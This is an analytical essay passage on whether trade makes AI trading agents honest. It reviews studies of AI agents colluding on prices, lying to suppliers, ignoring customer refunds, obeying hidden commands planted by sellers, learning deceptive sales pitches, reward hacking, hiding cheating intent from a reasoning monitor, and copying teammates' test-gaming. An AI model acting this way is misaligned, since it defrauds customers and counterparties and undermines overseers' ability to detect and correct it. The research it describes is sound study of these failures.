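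The same model can behave well in some ways and badly in others. Opus 5 fixed prices with its rivals, or tried to, in all six of its Arena games. The newer Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it kept lying to suppliers. It seems to have learned a rule against cartels rather than a general habit of fair dealing.

### When nobody checks

Refunds are the clearest case of a missing incentive. Across six Arena games, Opus 5 refunded its customers a total of $8.54, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). In one game, Opus 5 saw no clear penalty for ignoring refund emails and reasoned that doing so would save money and computing effort. The agents could report problems to "management", but every report got the same automatic reply saying that management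 might or might not act on it.

In terms of the honesty condition, Opus 5 put the chance of punishment at about zero and concluded that it should act selfishly. GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same lack of punishment from management but paid refunds anyway. These came to about $109 a game, or roughly 1% of its average final balance when it played alone. The missing penalty explains why a model could get away with ignoring customers, but not why Opus 5 took advantage of this so much more than GPT-5.6 Sol.

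The lies to suppliers are similar, because a supplier can't easily check what a buyer pays someone else. Opus 5.5 told the lie about the $1.00 sodas on day 6, with almost the whole year's business still ahead. The prospect of that business gave it little reason to be honest, because the supplier was so unlikely to find out.

Reputation is a weak constraint in this game for two other reasons. The year ends on a known date, when Andon Labs scores the balance, so the last-deal problem fully applies. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the competing agents in the Arena email each other under pseudonyms. An agent therefore can't carry a good or bad reputation from one game to the next.

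To test the doux commerce thesis directly, researchers would have to keep the model the same and vary how often it deals with the same partners, or whether new partners can see its record. Andon Labs mostly compares different models under the same rules, and neither Vending-Bench nor the other trading trials described here test the thesis directly. They show that agents often lie where Adam Smith would have expected a human dealer to lie, but not whether repeated dealings or a visible record would make them stop.

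An agent might also lie because it takes the trading for a game, as an honest person bluffs at poker. Petersson responds that nobody has established that models reliably tell a simulation from real business. That seems fair, so the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to put such a model in charge of purchasing. Andon Labs published its results only days after Anthropic had found less deception in Opus 5 than in its other recent models, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Both findings could be right, because Anthropic uses standard audits and Andon Labs uses a competitive market.

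As for obedience, Andon Labs told the models to make money and didn't tell them to lie. A human manager with the same instruction would usually understand that some ways of making money are off limits. Explicit rules seem to help. TechRepublic mentions a separate test of AI managers in which a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour in every model. An owner who writes only "maximise profit" therefore shares the blame for what follows, although Astra was given the same short instruction and didn't lie.

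### Real shops, few customers

Real businesses run by AI agents would be better evidence than simulations, but so far they have shown more about the agents' competence than their honesty. In the first phase of Project Vend, a snack shop in Anthropic's office, the agent was told to make a profit but lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. It also once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, which looks more like confusion than fraud.

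The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that better models and tools had made the business profitable by the second phase, though people could still manipulate it and it still ran into legal trouble. Petersson told Lichtenberg that after six months the machine was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring".

The customers behaved worse than the AI shopkeeper. Reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* talked another of these machines into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot. The reporters were testing it, and Anthropic's employees were mostly having fun, but it's hard to imagine either group doing the same to a person who ran a kiosk for a living. If people feel little obligation to be fair to an AI trader, then any improvement trade makes in manners may be lost for the human customers too.

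On 30 November 2026 Andon Labs let three of the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, start five real companies each, with $1,000 per company and no human help. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. The 15 companies made only 12 sales between them, according to the results page of Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. The rules required easy refunds, so even an agent that paid every refund promptly might only have been following them.

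### Buyers who take the first offer

A dishonest seller profits only if buyers believe the lies. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied buyers in a market simulated at Microsoft, where AI agents represented up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent searches, asks restaurants what they offer, and pays for one of the meals they propose. If the restaurant lacks outdoor seating, the meal counts as worthless to her, so an agent that believes false claims can waste her money.

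In this experiment, the researchers gave some restaurants fake Michelin listings, invented reviews, or warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. They also tried hidden commands that told the buyer's agent to ignore the competition. Because the researchers wrote the false claims, the experiment doesn't test whether AI sellers choose to lie. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these tricks. GPT-4o and two smaller open models often sent every payment to the restaurant with the hidden command. None of these models is newer than 2025, and the stronger ones already resisted most of the tricks, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes AI buyers will be harder to fool than people.

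A less obvious weakness was that every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never choosing the third. A restaurant that answered quickly therefore had a 10- to 30-fold advantage over one that answered slowly. When the list of search results grew from three businesses to 100, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, and most models still contacted only a few businesses.

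These agents took the first acceptable offer instead of haggling tirelessly, as economists expect, so they would have been poor at rewarding good sellers. In Klein and Leffler's theory, a firm stays honest because customers pay a little extra for a name they trust. An agent that takes the first acceptable offer pays that premium only by accident, so a restaurant would do better to spend its money on faster replies than on better food.

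Ratings might change this. Bansal and colleagues designed their platform so that researchers could add reviews later, but in the published experiments the market was static and no agent learned from earlier deals.

### What happens when sales shape the model

The models stayed the same throughout all of these trials. The eighteenth-century writers thought trade gradually changes the trader, and the nearest equivalent for an AI model is further training on its results as a seller.

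El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did this with two small open models, Qwen and Llama. Their method for sales had these steps:

1. The model reads a real product description from Amazon and writes two sales pitches.
2. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, say what they think of each pitch and choose one.
3. The researchers train the model to write more like the winning pitch. In a second version of the training, it also learns to predict what the customers thought.
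4. The trained model then writes pitches for products it hasn't seen before.

After training, Llama wrote pitches that simulated customers preferred to its old ones about 56% of the time. Real people preferred the new pitches at about the same rate, in 520 of 925 choices. The trained model also misdescribed products more often. In one example, the original model's pitch didn't mention what a watch case was made of, while the trained model's pitch promoted its "soft and flexible silicone material", which isn't in the product description.

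The paper's headline result is that a 6.3% gain in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. The absolute increase was small, as Llama's rate of misrepresentation rose from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about one more misleading pitch in every 300. The two headline figures also seem to come from different versions of the training, because misrepresentation rose by only 5.7% in the version with the 6.3% sales gain. Qwen's rate rose by more, from 0.91% to 1.43%, but its sales barely improved.

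El and Zou ran similar experiments with election messages and social media posts. Training on popularity increased harmful content in most of them. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. In Llama's posts, it fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

The incentives can explain the change, which went against the models' instructions to stay truthful. The simulated customers chose between two pitches and never received the product, so they couldn't discover that the case wasn't silicone or refuse to buy from the same seller again. Training turned these incentives into a tendency to exaggerate, which carried over to new products. A human trader would also learn to exaggerate in the kind of market El and Zou built. Buyers in the Ethiopian livestock markets, by contrast, could at least discover a month later that the cow was sick. A model trained on sales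 to customers who remember past purchases might learn something quite different.

### Small lessons that spread

The extra lies in the sales pitches are few and mostly petty. A bigger worry is that a model might learn something more general from them. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The models then gave harmful or deceptive answers on subjects that had nothing to do with code. This didn't happen when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The effect seems to depend less on the bad code than on what the examples imply about whoever wrote it.

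Later research found the same kind of spread from reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the grading to get a passing score. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites several studies in which models that learned to cheat on some tasks then misbehaved on unrelated ones. One of these studies used only harmless tasks. If a firm retrains its agents on revenue, a sale won by a false description is also a reward hack, much like the soft bolts. El and Zou mention defences that reduce the spread during training, but these also make the model less capable, so a firm in a competitive market might prefer not to use them.

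Punishing models for cheating doesn't reliably stop it. In an experiment by Baker and colleagues that Vaid describes, a monitor read the models' written reasoning during training and lowered their reward when it detected an intention to cheat. Under strong pressure to score well, the models kept cheating but stopped writing down that they intended to. Ricard's description of the merchant allows for a similar result, since it says he flees vice "or at least" looks decent.

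All of these studies trained models on bad behaviour, so they don't show whether the effects of a year of honest dealing would spread as widely, as a defender of doux commerce would hope.

### Cheating in company

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other without any training. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents had to write short programs rather than sell anything. Each program was checked by tests, one of which was faulty and always failed correct code. The instructions told agents to report such a problem and forbade code that merely produced the answer the test expected.

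Seven percent of the agents that worked alone broke the rule. Among agents that could see a record of their teammates' work, 4% cheated when the record contained only honest work, and 94% cheated when it contained a cheat marked as accepted.

The agents were disobeying an instruction, but much of the effect came from signs that the system appeared to accept cheating in practice. A single sentence saying that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests made 44% of agents cheat even when they had no teammate to copy. When the record stated that an audit had later reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

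Permission explains only part of the cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw those cheats still cheated. Honest code could never pass, so the teammate's cheat was also the only working solution they saw.

The timing of a warning mattered a lot. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test before anyone had accepted the cheat, 20% of agents went on to copy it, compared with 82% when the warning came after it had been accepted. In a firm run by many agents, an objection might therefore help most before the first dishonest sale is recorded as revenue.

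Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted cheat led 11% of agents to cheat in the next round and 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But none of the 3,055 agents given a second programming problem cheated, so whether agents cheat depends heavily on the details of the task.

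The habit didn't last long either. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate fell to 39%, against the same 32%. Children who copy a selfish adult may still be selfish months later, but these models had fixed parameters, and the bad example mostly stopped affecting them when the conversation ended. The agents seem to have adapted to their surroundings with little change in character. A firm that keeps one long shared record for all its agents would lose the benefit of this forgetting.

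Models also differed in how they responded to a teammate's cheating. Seeing a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% in the much older GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

Opus 5.5, which invented a price list to pressure a supplier, was honest on the programming task, even though cheating was easy, a colleague had got away with it and the system seemed to approve. On Vending-Bench, it lied to a stranger to save 35 cents on a soda. This may be partly because the programming task stated the rule explicitly, while nobody had told the model not to bluff on Vending-Bench. Its training may also have covered tests more thoroughly than haggling. Either way, a supplier deciding whether to believe its emails would learn very little from its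 honesty on the programming task.
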